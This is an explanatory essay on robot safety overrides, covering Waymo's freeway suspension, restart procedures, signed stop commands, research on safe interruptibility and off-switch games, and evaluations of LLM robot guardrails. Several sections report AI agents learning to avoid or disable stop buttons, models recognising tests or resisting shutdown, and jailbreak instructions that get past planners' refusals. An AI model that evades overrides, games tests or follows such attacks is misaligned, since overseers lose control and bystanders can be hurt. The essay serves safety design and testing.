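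Nobody was hurt at the Route 101 closure. The DMV based its decision on repeated incursions into construction zones containing workers and equipment. It called these incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesperson said the incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents on 18 May.

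Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in its other markets too. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that its surface-street service continued, with more than half a million trips a week. Days later the company issued two federal safety recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls were for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

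Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a software update handles the recall, but Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the filing contained no final fix for the closed lanes. Hale's account fits better with the cars' continued absence from freeways.

To return, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The DMV will review the evidence and decide, but has set no date.

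The restriction was proportionate in that it removed the cars from the roads where they had repeatedly failed and left the rest of the service running. The DMV's April 2026 rules let it limit a fleet's size, locations or speed, or the weather it operates in. The DMV can also revoke a permit, and the law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", one of the grounds for revocation. A regulator is more likely to use a narrower power early, because it doesn't have to shut down a whole service to deal with one kind of road.

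The order was still slow compared with an onboard override, coming six days after the Burlingame incident and nearly six months after the ones in May. A regulator can act on a pattern of incidents, but someone on the road has to deal with the car in front of them. The police officers on Interstate 280 were in effect trying to trigger an override, but the car didn't treat their signals as a command.

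The case also supports having someone other than whoever repairs a robot approve its return to service. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, announced software updates and resumed in late July. Just over three months later, its cars entered another closure. This time Waymo must satisfy the DMV before it can resume.

### Restarting the robot

A hospital can't investigate every failed test. But in the earlier example of a company with 1,000 robots, only about one robot a day would fail two independent tests, and for that robot a full procedure is affordable:

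1. **Keep the stop in force.** Resetting the button, reconnecting the power or restoring the radio link must not make the robot move. Staff first remove anyone the robot is holding and check the area around it.
2. **Preserve the AI.** The ethical core should save the frozen AI before anything shuts it down. If part of the AI runs on other servers, engineers need to save that part from the same moment.
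3. **Preserve the failed copy and the logs.** If the core saved the copy's state at the start of the test, engineers can replay the failure exactly, on a computer with no connection to any motors.
4. **Find the cause.** The AI may have learned something harmful, but the fault may also lie in a sensor, the simulation or the test's idea of the norm.
5. **Repair and retest.** The AI has to pass the scenario it failed, new variations of it, and the old tests, in case the repair has damaged something else.
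6. **Get approval from someone who didn't make the repair.** For a serious violation, this person should come from outside the maker and the department that needs the robot back.
7. **Start with limits.** The robot might work at half speed for a week, without lifting anyone, and take tests more often.
8. **Start it deliberately.** A trained person who can see the robot and its surroundings gives a separate start command.

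The logs need to go back far enough to include when the AI went wrong. California's data recorders cover only the 30 seconds before a collision, according to California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. A recording that short may explain a crash but not a gradual change in learned behaviour. In the earlier example, regular tests caught nearly every faulty AI within half an hour, so engineers would need about 30 minutes of logs from before the failed test, and more if tests are irregular.

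The law also sets minimum periods for keeping records. Article 19 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Data Governance Signal reports that the 2026 amendments delayed this requirement but did not change its substance. The Machinery Regulation requires data on the decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to remain available for a year.

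Retesting the AI on only the scenario it failed proves little, because engineers may have fixed only its answer to that scenario. If the AI handles 300 independently varied versions of the scenario without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such scenarios is below 1%. Loading an earlier version of the AI is quicker, but if that version keeps learning in the same surroundings, it may develop the same fault.

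Each step in relaxing the limits should require new evidence. When a company wants to change the conditions in which its driverless cars operate, the California DMV requires an updated safety case and normally at least 25,000 miles of testing on public roads. A hospital could likewise let the robot carry meals after 200 hours without a failed test, but let it carry patients only after many supervised lifts with a weighted dummy.

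## Protecting the override from intruders and from the robot's learning

Rules about who may stop a robot are useless if an intruder can send the same commands. A robot that learns from rewards may also learn to resist being overridden, because it can get more reward when nobody interrupts it.

### Forged, blocked and fleet-wide stops

Gong, Chen and colleagues' survey *SoK* (2026) notes that robots that run on large pretrained models inherit older weaknesses, such as vulnerability to fake sensor signals and insecure communication links. An intruder who controls a robot's cloud service can also change the information its AI relies on. A remote override gives intruders another link to attack, through which they could control the motors.

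An intruder could forge a stop command to halt a robot that is working properly. To prevent this, the sender has to sign each message with a secret key. The usual protections against network errors aren't enough. A checksum, for example, reveals that interference has changed a message, but an intruder can calculate a correct checksum for a forged one.

An intruder could also jam the radio, which would keep stop commands from reaching the robot. A robot that needs a regular heartbeat signal to keep running would halt instead, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could stop it. Keeping the norms test and the exit plan on the robot limits the damage in both cases.

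Signatures conflict with the principle that anyone should be able to stop a robot. A visitor whose sleeve is caught in a robot's elbow has no key. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, allow for a digitally signed stop message and say that a robot should be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, not by anyone at any time. Designers can specify a physical button that needs no key, because whoever presses it has to be standing next to the robot and can stop only that one. Commands from further away need more proof:

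| Control | Proof required | Worst an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | None | Halt one robot at a time, in person |
| Remote stop | Message signed with the stop key | Halt robots from anywhere, up to a set rate |
| Remote steering | Message signed with a separate key | Drive a robot into someone, within its speed and force limits |
| Fleet-wide stop | Two keys held by different people | Halt every robot |

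Separate keys for stopping and steering matter because many people need to be able to stop a robot, but few need to steer it. With separate keys, a thief who takes a nurse's tablet may stop robots needlessly but can't drive one down the stairs.

A limit on the rate of remote stops reduces the number of robots an intruder can halt. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and the device that signs stop messages signs at most 10 a minute. An intruder who takes over the control room's computers, but not the signing device, can halt at most 50 robots in the five minutes before staff notice. The limit also slows the company, which would need 100 minutes to halt the whole fleet after discovering a dangerous fault. The two keys for a fleet-wide stop let the company act faster.

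Authentication can also make the robot reject a genuine stop command, for example if a certificate has expired. When the robot can't verify a message, it could slow down briefly and run a norms test instead of ignoring the message. It should limit how often it does this, or an intruder could keep it slow all day.

### Turning an ethical module against people

An intruder who can change the override's software can do more harm than one who can only trigger it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how small the change can be. They put two 60-centimetre humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons on the floor, one of which earned a reward. One robot stood in for a human who didn't know which button was correct. The other had this information and could walk to either button, point at either one or do nothing. About once a second, its "ethical layer" predicted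 the result of each action and scored it for the human (q_h) and for the robot (q_e).

A single line of code turned these scores into the value q that the robot maximised:

- With q = q_h, the robot pointed out the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one.
- With q = q_e, it went to the correct button itself and ignored what the human was doing.
- With q = −q_h, it directed the human away from the correct button. If the human was already heading for the wrong one, it did nothing.

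The harmful versions used the same predictions as the helpful one. The ethical core has a similar weak point in its lists of expected and unacceptable outcomes. If an intruder swapped the two lists, the core would shut down robots that help casualties and pass those that wound bystanders.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They doubt this would deter determined designers or hackers, and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation. They are right about a dishonest maker, who controls both the robot and the check. But a hospital also has to worry about outsiders, and signed software makes it harder for them to tamper with the robot. The experiment began with full access to the code, so it doesn't show how easily an outsider could get that access.

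Limiting the override's abilities also helps, because an intruder can do little with a fallback controller that can only run a few stored exit movements under a force limit set in separate hardware. The controller doesn't need to predict what a patient will do if the robot points at something, so its designers should leave that ability out.

### How a robot learns to avoid being stopped

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The outdoor job therefore earns only about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

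A robot can learn to avoid interruptions even if it can't disable the button. In another of their examples, one job earns a reward of 0.9 per step and is never interrupted, while another earns 1 per step but may be interrupted. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions the better job is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and the other is worth 1.8. If the override acts at least half the time, the better job is worth at most 1.75, and a robot that takes interruptions into account chooses the worse one.

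Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't change what it eventually learns. It should come to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on one term in the learning rule. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value Q of each action by adding the reward r to the value of what comes next, discounted by γ:

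- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next situation, even if the override forces the robot to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, so a forced stop lowers the value it assigns to the actions that led to the stop. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and that Sarsa becomes so if its updates use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

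Their proofs require the override to ignore some stop commands, which a safety engineer would find hard to accept. If the override always stopped the robot in the same place, the robot would never learn what lies beyond it. The share of commands ignored shrinks towards zero, but it can shrink slowly. Under one permitted schedule, the override ignores a share c/ln t of commands after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 0.1, it still ignores 0.7% of commands after a million steps, which is worse than the 0.44% failure rate of a single hardware channel with yearly inspections. A robot could do this part of its learning in simulation, where an ignored stop command hurts nobody.

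Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every learning method could be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient methods, which engineers often use to train robots, among those that must be modified first. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found that a robot's response to overrides depends on what its learning method optimises. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, give a robot reason to avoid overrides. It may hide from oversight, disable the switch, or choose actions that don't trigger the override. Q-learning gives it no such reason, but a robot that ignores changes to its actions also won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

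Safe interruptibility also does little to correct a robot that breaks norms, because it assumes that the reward is right. If the rescue robot were safely interruptible and an override blocked its every attempt to wound a bystander, it would keep trying, because its reward is wrong and it learns as if the blocks never happened. Engineers would still have to correct the reward or retrain the AI.

The kind of override may also affect whether a robot learns to disable it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulated a learning "child" that could switch off a "mother" overseeing it. When the mother's interventions stopped the child, it often switched her off, in all five runs of each version. When she corrected its actions instead, it almost never did. The simulation was small, but it suggests another advantage of replacing a robot's action over halting the robot.

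A robot shouldn't necessarily be indifferent to being stopped. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops an older requirement that an AI never try to cause its own shutdown, because encouraging a shutdown may be right if the AI's actions would lead to catastrophe. For instance, a care robot that detects a failing shoulder motor should ask for an override before it lifts anyone.

### Diverting the AI into a simulation

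Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, tried to keep a robot from noticing that it loses reward when someone presses the button. They considered giving the robot extra reward for each interruption, but the right amount is hard to calculate. If it is too small, the robot still gains by disabling the button, and if it is too large, the robot has a reason to cause interruptions.

In this design, the button connects the AI's sensors and motor commands to a simulated copy of its surroundings. The AI continues its task there and still receives reward, while a person controls the real robot remotely. When the person releases the button, a copy of the AI that can't learn controls the real robot until it reaches a state with the highest reward the AI has ever received. The original AI then returns to the real world.

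Riedl and Harrison tested this in a small grid world. The robot earned 10 points for each step in the task square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and pressed the button about 50 times in each 1,000-step trial, and each press moved the robot away from its task.

| Interruptions | Total reward | Did the robot disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,967 | No |
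| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with the full diversion | 9,967 | No |
| During training, with an immediate return to the real world | 9,758 | No |

The robot that disabled the button scored only 22 points less than one that nobody interrupted. With the full diversion, the AI received the maximum reward, although its body spent 263 steps away from the task. The gradual return was also necessary. When the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for leaving the task square, the robot with the immediate return disabled the button every time, and the robot with the full procedure never did.

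A collapsed building is harder to simulate perfectly than a grid world. The robot may learn to avoid the button if the simulated task is noticeably harder than the real one, or to press it if the simulated task is easier. Riedl and Harrison haven't proved that the method always works, and they offer no guarantee if the AI can inspect and change its own code.

The return procedure is also unsuitable after a failed norms test. The rescue robot earns its highest reward by reporting wounded people, so the copy that controls its body would look for someone to report, and might wound a bystander in order to report them. Diversion suits interruptions unrelated to a fault in the AI, such as bringing the warehouse robot in from the rain.

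### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the robot a reason to accept a veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person makes good decisions, the robot can infer from a veto that the action would have been harmful, so it serves its own goal better by leaving the switch working.

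Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

A perfect judge would allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the judge makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This falls below 1 when e is above about 0.46. The robot should therefore defer even to a poor judge, as long as the judge is somewhat better than a coin toss.

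A confident robot has less reason to defer. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is worth less once the judge's error rate, e, exceeds 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

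Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

### Replacing the human judge with a norms test

An automatic test usually has different rates for its two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that an action is good, G its benefit if it is good and L its harm if it isn't. If the test wrongly blocks a share f of good actions and misses a share m of bad ones, deferring is worth

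pG(1 − f) − (1 − p)Lm

The test in the earlier examples has an f of 0.1% and an m of 5%. With the original odds, deferring to the test is worth about 6.7, compared with 1 for acting immediately.

In ordinary work, though, nearly every action is acceptable. If only 1 in 100,000 is bad, the test prevents an average loss of 0.00019 per action, while its false alarms cause an average loss of 0.01, over 50 times as much. Deferring is then worthwhile only if a bad action does more than about 105 times as much harm as a good action does good. A robot or owner who made this calculation would have a reason to avoid the test in everyday tasks.

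A robot has less reason to avoid a milder override. If a false alarm only delays a good action rather than cancelling it, and a tenth of the benefit is lost, deferring to the override is worthwhile once the harm is about 11 times the benefit. Slowing the robot and testing it again before stopping it therefore reduces its incentive to avoid the override, as well as the benefit lost to false stops.

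The game wouldn't make the rescue robot defer, because its goal isn't to benefit people, and a veto that protects a bystander only reduces the robot's reward.

### Objections to the model

Even with the right goal, a robot may have reasons not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot can learn what the person wants only from the veto. If it had another source of this information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A robot that could run its own copy of the norms test would have such a source.

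In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether an AI would always value the information in a veto. An AI may avoid information that could mislead it if it gives special weight to the worst outcome or isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly. It may also mishear the answer. In one example, an assistant considers booking a hotel that is worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with all values equally likely. On average, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. With these figures, a 2% chance of confusing yes with no would make asking the worse choice.

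Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an AI may do better by bypassing a perfectly rational person when each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, the person knows which version of an operating system a computer runs, and the AI knows which version a piece of code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

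| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Giving the person more information doesn't reliably help, and can make the AI defer less.

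However, the AI never loses anything by deferring to a judge that has all the relevant information the AI has. This is a reason to give the norms test all the robot's sensor data. The ethical core has that data, but it doesn't have direct access to what the AI has learned from earlier experience.

Programming errors can also remove the incentive to obey. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built examples in which a mistake in the AI's model of reward leaves it with no reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey recommends considering systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified module instead of on the AI's whole model of what people want.

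### Hiding the test and acting from beneath the AI

The ethical core comes close to what Carey recommends. It runs in a layer the AI can't reach and freezes the AI from there, so the takeover works whatever the AI's reward is. This is the stronger half of Arnold and Scheutz's answer, as long as the software separating the layers has no flaw.

However, that separation doesn't cover the robot's body. Riedl and Harrison point out that a robot can discover that it earns more reward after locking a door without knowing about a stop button. The core can start a test only when its simulation matches the robot's sensor readings, so it may run fewer tests in cluttered or fast-changing places. A robot that lost reward through shutdowns could drift towards such places without knowing about the core. The override should therefore treat a long gap between completed tests as a fault and slow the robot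 down.

Arnold and Scheutz also rely on secrecy. They argue that the AI can't learn which action led to a shutdown, because the violation took place only in the copy's simulated world. This is convincing for one AI while it runs, but engineers also choose which version to install next. If they favour versions that worked longest without a shutdown, they will select for AIs that pass the tests for any reason, including because they recognise them. Langlois and Everitt's analysis supports this concern, since overrides affect a search for the highest total reward even if they are never directly observed. Engineers should leave shutdowns out of the reward and judge new versions on scenarios that weren't used to select them.

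Recent AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that researchers have also observed some models resisting shutdown. Arnold and Scheutz's design therefore can't rely on secrecy alone. The core would never catch an AI that recognised every test and behaved well in it. If the AI recognised half the tests at random and behaved well in those, the chance of detection in the earlier example would fall from 80% to 40%, and the average wait before a test caught a bad AI would rise from 7.5 to 20 minutes.

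The design is already public, in a paper and a patent. Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows how a system works and keep only the key secret. Designers of a norms test can likewise keep the scenarios and test times secret and replace them regularly. They should also keep some scenarios from the robot's maker, because hiding a test from the AI doesn't hide it from the engineers who build the robot. Those engineers could program the robot to recognize the test, as Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to recognize emissions tests.

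Keeping the test secret also conflicts with the off-switch game, because an AI can't treat the test's verdict as information about what people want if it doesn't know the test exists. A robot could have both a hidden test and a visible human veto, but only the veto would give it a reason to defer. A force limit enforced in separate hardware needs neither the hidden test nor the veto, and it protects a patient's arm even if the AI knows exactly what the limit is.

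## Testing the override before relying on it

An override with a sensible threshold, certified hardware and well-guarded keys can still make a robot drop the patient it is trying to put down. Engineers have to trigger the override deliberately, many times, before anyone depends on it. They should start with the easiest and safest tests, such as those that use recordings, so that they find faults before the robot is holding a person.

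### Six stages of testing

1. Test the verdict by itself. Give the norms test recorded or simulated scenes whose correct answers people have settled beforehand. Include plenty of acceptable behaviour, and pairs of scenes that differ in one detail, such as a knife moving towards a chopping board and the same knife moving towards a hand.
2. Inject faults. Cover a camera, freeze a joint sensor at its last reading, delay or drop radio messages, and crash the norms monitor while the robot is moving. Each time, the robot should follow the exit plan that its designers chose for that fault.
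3. Trigger a takeover in every phase of the task, at random moments. The earthquake robot's exit plan has seven phases. If a takeover makes the robot fall only during 5% of each stride, 30 random takeovers have a 21% chance of missing the problem, and 60 have a 5% chance. Sixty per phase makes 420 takeovers, or 28 hours at four minutes each.
4. Stop the robot with loads and people present. Begin with a weighted dummy that records impacts and pressure, then have people step into the robot's path while it puts the dummy down. Volunteers can replace the dummy last, a few centimetres above a mattress, because they can report a painful grip.
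5. Let the robot do ordinary work for weeks, with no staged violations, and count the false stops.
6. After each update, repeat every test that the change could affect.

From the third stage on, engineers should also run the same tasks with the override switched off, using dummies instead of people. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) makes this comparison on a real robot. In 18 runs with its safety filter on, the robot succeeded in 61.1% and never collided. With the filter off, it succeeded just as often but collided in 27.8% of runs. In one failure, the position tracker gave a wrong reading and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided obstacles because the filter relied only on a laser distance sensor. Engineers testing such a system should therefore give top priority to injecting a fault in the laser sensor.

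A second comparison uses random stops, because a robot that stops more often has fewer chances to do harm. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot reject some of its own movements at random, as often as their risk checker did. Random rejection lowered the share of hazardous runs only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while the checker lowered it to 10.0%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right movements to stop.

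### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | Share of staged violations that the override lets through | The monitor keeps its own score |
| False stops | Stops per hour of ordinary work | Every test scene contains a violation |
| Time to safe state | Longest time from the start of the violation to the end state | The clock stops at the verdict |
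| Harm caused by the stop | Falls, drops, contact forces and blocked exits | The robot carries nothing |
| Tasks still completed | Share of ordinary tasks finished, with the override on and off | The tasks never come near a limit |

A test can undercount violations if it relies on the override's own log. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks that run while a simulated robot works, and tests them in 90 episodes per task. Its violation count comes from its own safety layer's log, so it may miss violations that the layer can't recognise. An independent observer should count the violations, preferably from video and without knowing whether the override was on.

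Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, also call for measures that grade failures by severity. If a test only counts failures, an override that fails to prevent ten rude remarks gets the same score as one that fails to prevent ten broken ribs.

### A governor that reads the task description

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built a governor for a simulated robot arm. A small language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, reads a description of the task and estimates the probability p that it is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score:

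R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U is one minus the model's highest probability, and V is the variance of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a fixed safe pose instead of doing the task.

The last two terms are meant to make the governor more cautious when the model's prediction is uncertain, but they nearly cancel each other. U is largest when the prediction is least certain and V is largest when it is most certain, so together they always add between 0.05 and 0.1. A threshold on R has the same effect as one on p.

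On 2,782 descriptions held back from training, the model missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe tasks (33%) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). Its error on these descriptions grew during training while its error on the training examples shrank, a sign that it was memorising them.

The model did poorly in this first-stage test. The paper claims that the governor improves safety without slowing the arm's work much, but it gives no figures for stops or completed tasks. The model reads only text, so it can't detect whether a child has just walked up to the arm. Nobody has tested the safe pose on a real arm, or on an arm that is holding something.

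### A care robot's rules

De Sanctis and colleagues tested more of the sequence with SLEEC@run.time, their enforcer for a humanoid rehabilitation robot. They generated 750 random combinations of conditions for its nine rules, such as "the user is not exercising" and "the user has already been encouraged". The enforcer ran on a separate computer and sent instructions over Wi-Fi to a small wheeled robot used in place of the humanoid. It chose the expected response all 750 times. The instructions took 76 milliseconds to arrive on average and 104 at most.

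The researchers then made up 110 larger sets of rules and ran another 5,500 cases. The rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but stayed at about 15 milliseconds or less for rule sets as large as those in earlier research.

The 750 correct responses show that the software applies the rules as written, but not that the robot can tell when a patient is in pain, because the researchers supplied the conditions directly. They also worked out the expected responses from the same rules, so a bad rule would have passed. Four academics who had published on rules of this kind reviewed the set, but no patients or nurses did.

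The researchers demonstrated only one rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, which covers what to do when a patient stops exercising. The ARI version doesn't yet enforce time limits, such as the minute's rest before the next exercise. The robot could only show an exercise or ask a question in response, so stopping it couldn't have hurt anyone. The evaluation covered correctness, delay and growth in the number of rules, but not what happens when the connection is lost or the enforcer crashes.

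### A halt that rejects every later action

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a spoken or written command before the robot plans anything. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user. Fixed rules then determine whether SafeGate accepts the command, rejects it or prompts a person for missing information.

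An accepted command gets a "task safety contract" that lists conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that trigger an immediate halt. A monitor checks these conditions before and after each action. Once it has halted the robot, it rejects every later action, so the planner can't override the halt.

SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe commands and blocked 6 of 83 safe ones. The plan checker RoboGuard accepted 39 of the unsafe commands and blocked 21 of the safe ones. The language model GPT-4o, used alone, accepted no unsafe commands but blocked 40 safe ones. SafeGate should have requested more information for every ambiguous command but did so for only 28% of them.

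Across 30 scenarios in a household simulator, SafeGate let no hazardous tasks through, while RoboGuard let 28 through. But all 30 scenarios were hazardous, so a gate that refused every command would have matched SafeGate's score.

These figures cover only the decision to accept a command. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts and the halt on a real robot but describe the results without counts. The permanent halt is the riskiest part of the design for a robot that carries people, because it blocks "every later action", including lowering the person to the ground. The exit plan would have to be exempt from the monitor's ban, and engineers would have to trigger the halt in every phase to check that the plan still runs.

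### RoboGuard in other hands

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system designed to withstand hostile instructions. A language model turns RoboGuard's general rules into specific ones. It receives the robot's map of rooms and objects but never the user's request. A conventional program then checks each plan against those specific rules.

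Tests of RoboGuard used seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, each worded in ten ways and tried in three simulated settings. With instructions crafted to get past the planner's own refusals, the robot accepted harmful plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The latter rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal workings. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful plans and allowed all 10 safe ones.

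Independent tests gave worse results. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RoboGuard with five other systems in a household simulator, using 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks. Averaged over five kinds of hostile instruction, 47.7% of unsafe tasks ended in harm without protection and 23.9% with RoboGuard. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of unsafe tasks, too few to explain the whole 24-point fall unless the count omits cases where it made the planner try again.

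RoboGuard's designers gave it three rules, about privacy, physical harm and dangerous areas, and tested it mainly on where a robot goes. The independent tests involved household hazards such as fire and poisoning. That difference probably explains part of the gap in results, and it is a reason for a hospital to run its own tests with its own norms.

No system in the comparison was best on every measure:

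| Override | Unsafe tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Running time compared with no override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | 1 |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard (trained model, checks plans) | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | About 1 |
| RoboSafe (checks every action) | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

The robot that RoboSafe protected barely functioned on safe tasks, yet RoboSafe would clearly come first in a test that counted only harm. Wang and colleagues also found that the trained models missed more hostile instructions when given a camera image. When checking plans, Llama Guard missed 44% from text alone and 66% with the image.

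All of this took place in simulation, where a blocked task simply ends. A real robot would still have been holding the pan.

### Rules inferred from a camera image

RoboGuard needs an accurate map, but its successor, CORE, works without one. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes how CORE uses a model that understands images to infer rules, such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign, from what the robot sees. Other software marks the forbidden area on a grid, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of it.

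CORE behaved correctly in 95% of 60 simulated trials, half of which steered the robot towards a violation. A filter that only avoided obstacles behaved correctly in 50%, because it prevented none of the violations. On Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE behaved correctly in 26 of 30 trials. It failed to prevent 2 of 15 violations and wrongly interfered with 2 of 15 safe trips.

The researchers also traced each failure to its source, so engineers know what to repair. On Spot, most failures came from misjudging where something was or failing to recognise it, and none came from enforcing the boundary. In simulation, some failures happened because the right rule arrived too late. The image model takes about 4.1 seconds to answer, and in that time the robot in the hospital corridor would travel more than 6 metres.

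CORE handles norms about where a robot may go. Its trials involved traffic cones, signs and pavements, and didn't cover norms about touching people or what happens when a robot stops while carrying a load.

### Retreating on a real arm

Shan and colleagues ran the most careful physical test of the group, on an industrial robot arm. Before the arm carries out each short series of commands, its AI predicts what the cameras would see as a result. A separate small network called Safe-Guard uses this prediction to score the risk in 32 milliseconds. If the risk is too high, the arm backs off a short way and the AI proposes something else.

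The researchers staged three kinds of hazard in 20 layouts each and ran every layout with and without Safe-Guard. Two observers who didn't know which runs used Safe-Guard counted hazards from the videos. They counted 43 in the 60 runs without it and 6 in the 60 runs with it. With a collision check based on depth measurements instead, the count was 19. Safe-Guard raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles. In 200 ordinary trials, the arm completed 74.0% of its tasks with Safe-Guard and 75.5% without.

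In 400 simulated runs, a collision check with perfect knowledge of every object's shape cut unwanted contacts from 52 to 11, but dropped or falling objects only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard cut dropped or falling objects to 25. Testing an override only for collisions would miss this difference, which is especially relevant to a robot that carries people.

Safe-Guard cut hazardous runs by 60% on the tasks it had trained on, but by only 42% on four new ones. It also relies on predictions from the AI it monitors, so it becomes less accurate when those predictions are wrong. When the researchers gave it predicted images from a different scene, its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points.

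A general-purpose model wouldn't easily replace Safe-Guard. On 300 questions about whether a movement was hazardous, Safe-Guard averaged 94.2%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither general-purpose model had special training or saw the predicted images.

Backing away is a good response during the arm's ordinary tasks, such as stacking cups and picking up fruit, but it could injure someone whose wrist is in the gripper.

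### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an override fails in a share p of the cases in which it should act. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, engineers look for the p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the override's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, as it did for the norms test. At four minutes each, 3,000 physical takeovers take 200 hours. Doing that for each of the seven phases would take 1,400 hours.

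Several of the prototypes had perfect scores in small tests, which leave room for much higher failure rates. For the smallest tests the table uses the exact formula, because 3/n is slightly too high:

| Test | Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| De Sanctis and colleagues: correct response to given conditions | 750 | 0.4% |
| Obi and colleagues: unsafe commands not accepted | 100 | 3% |
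| Ravichandran and colleagues: harmful plans blocked on a real robot | 35 | 8% |
| *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*: real runs without a collision | 18 | 15% |

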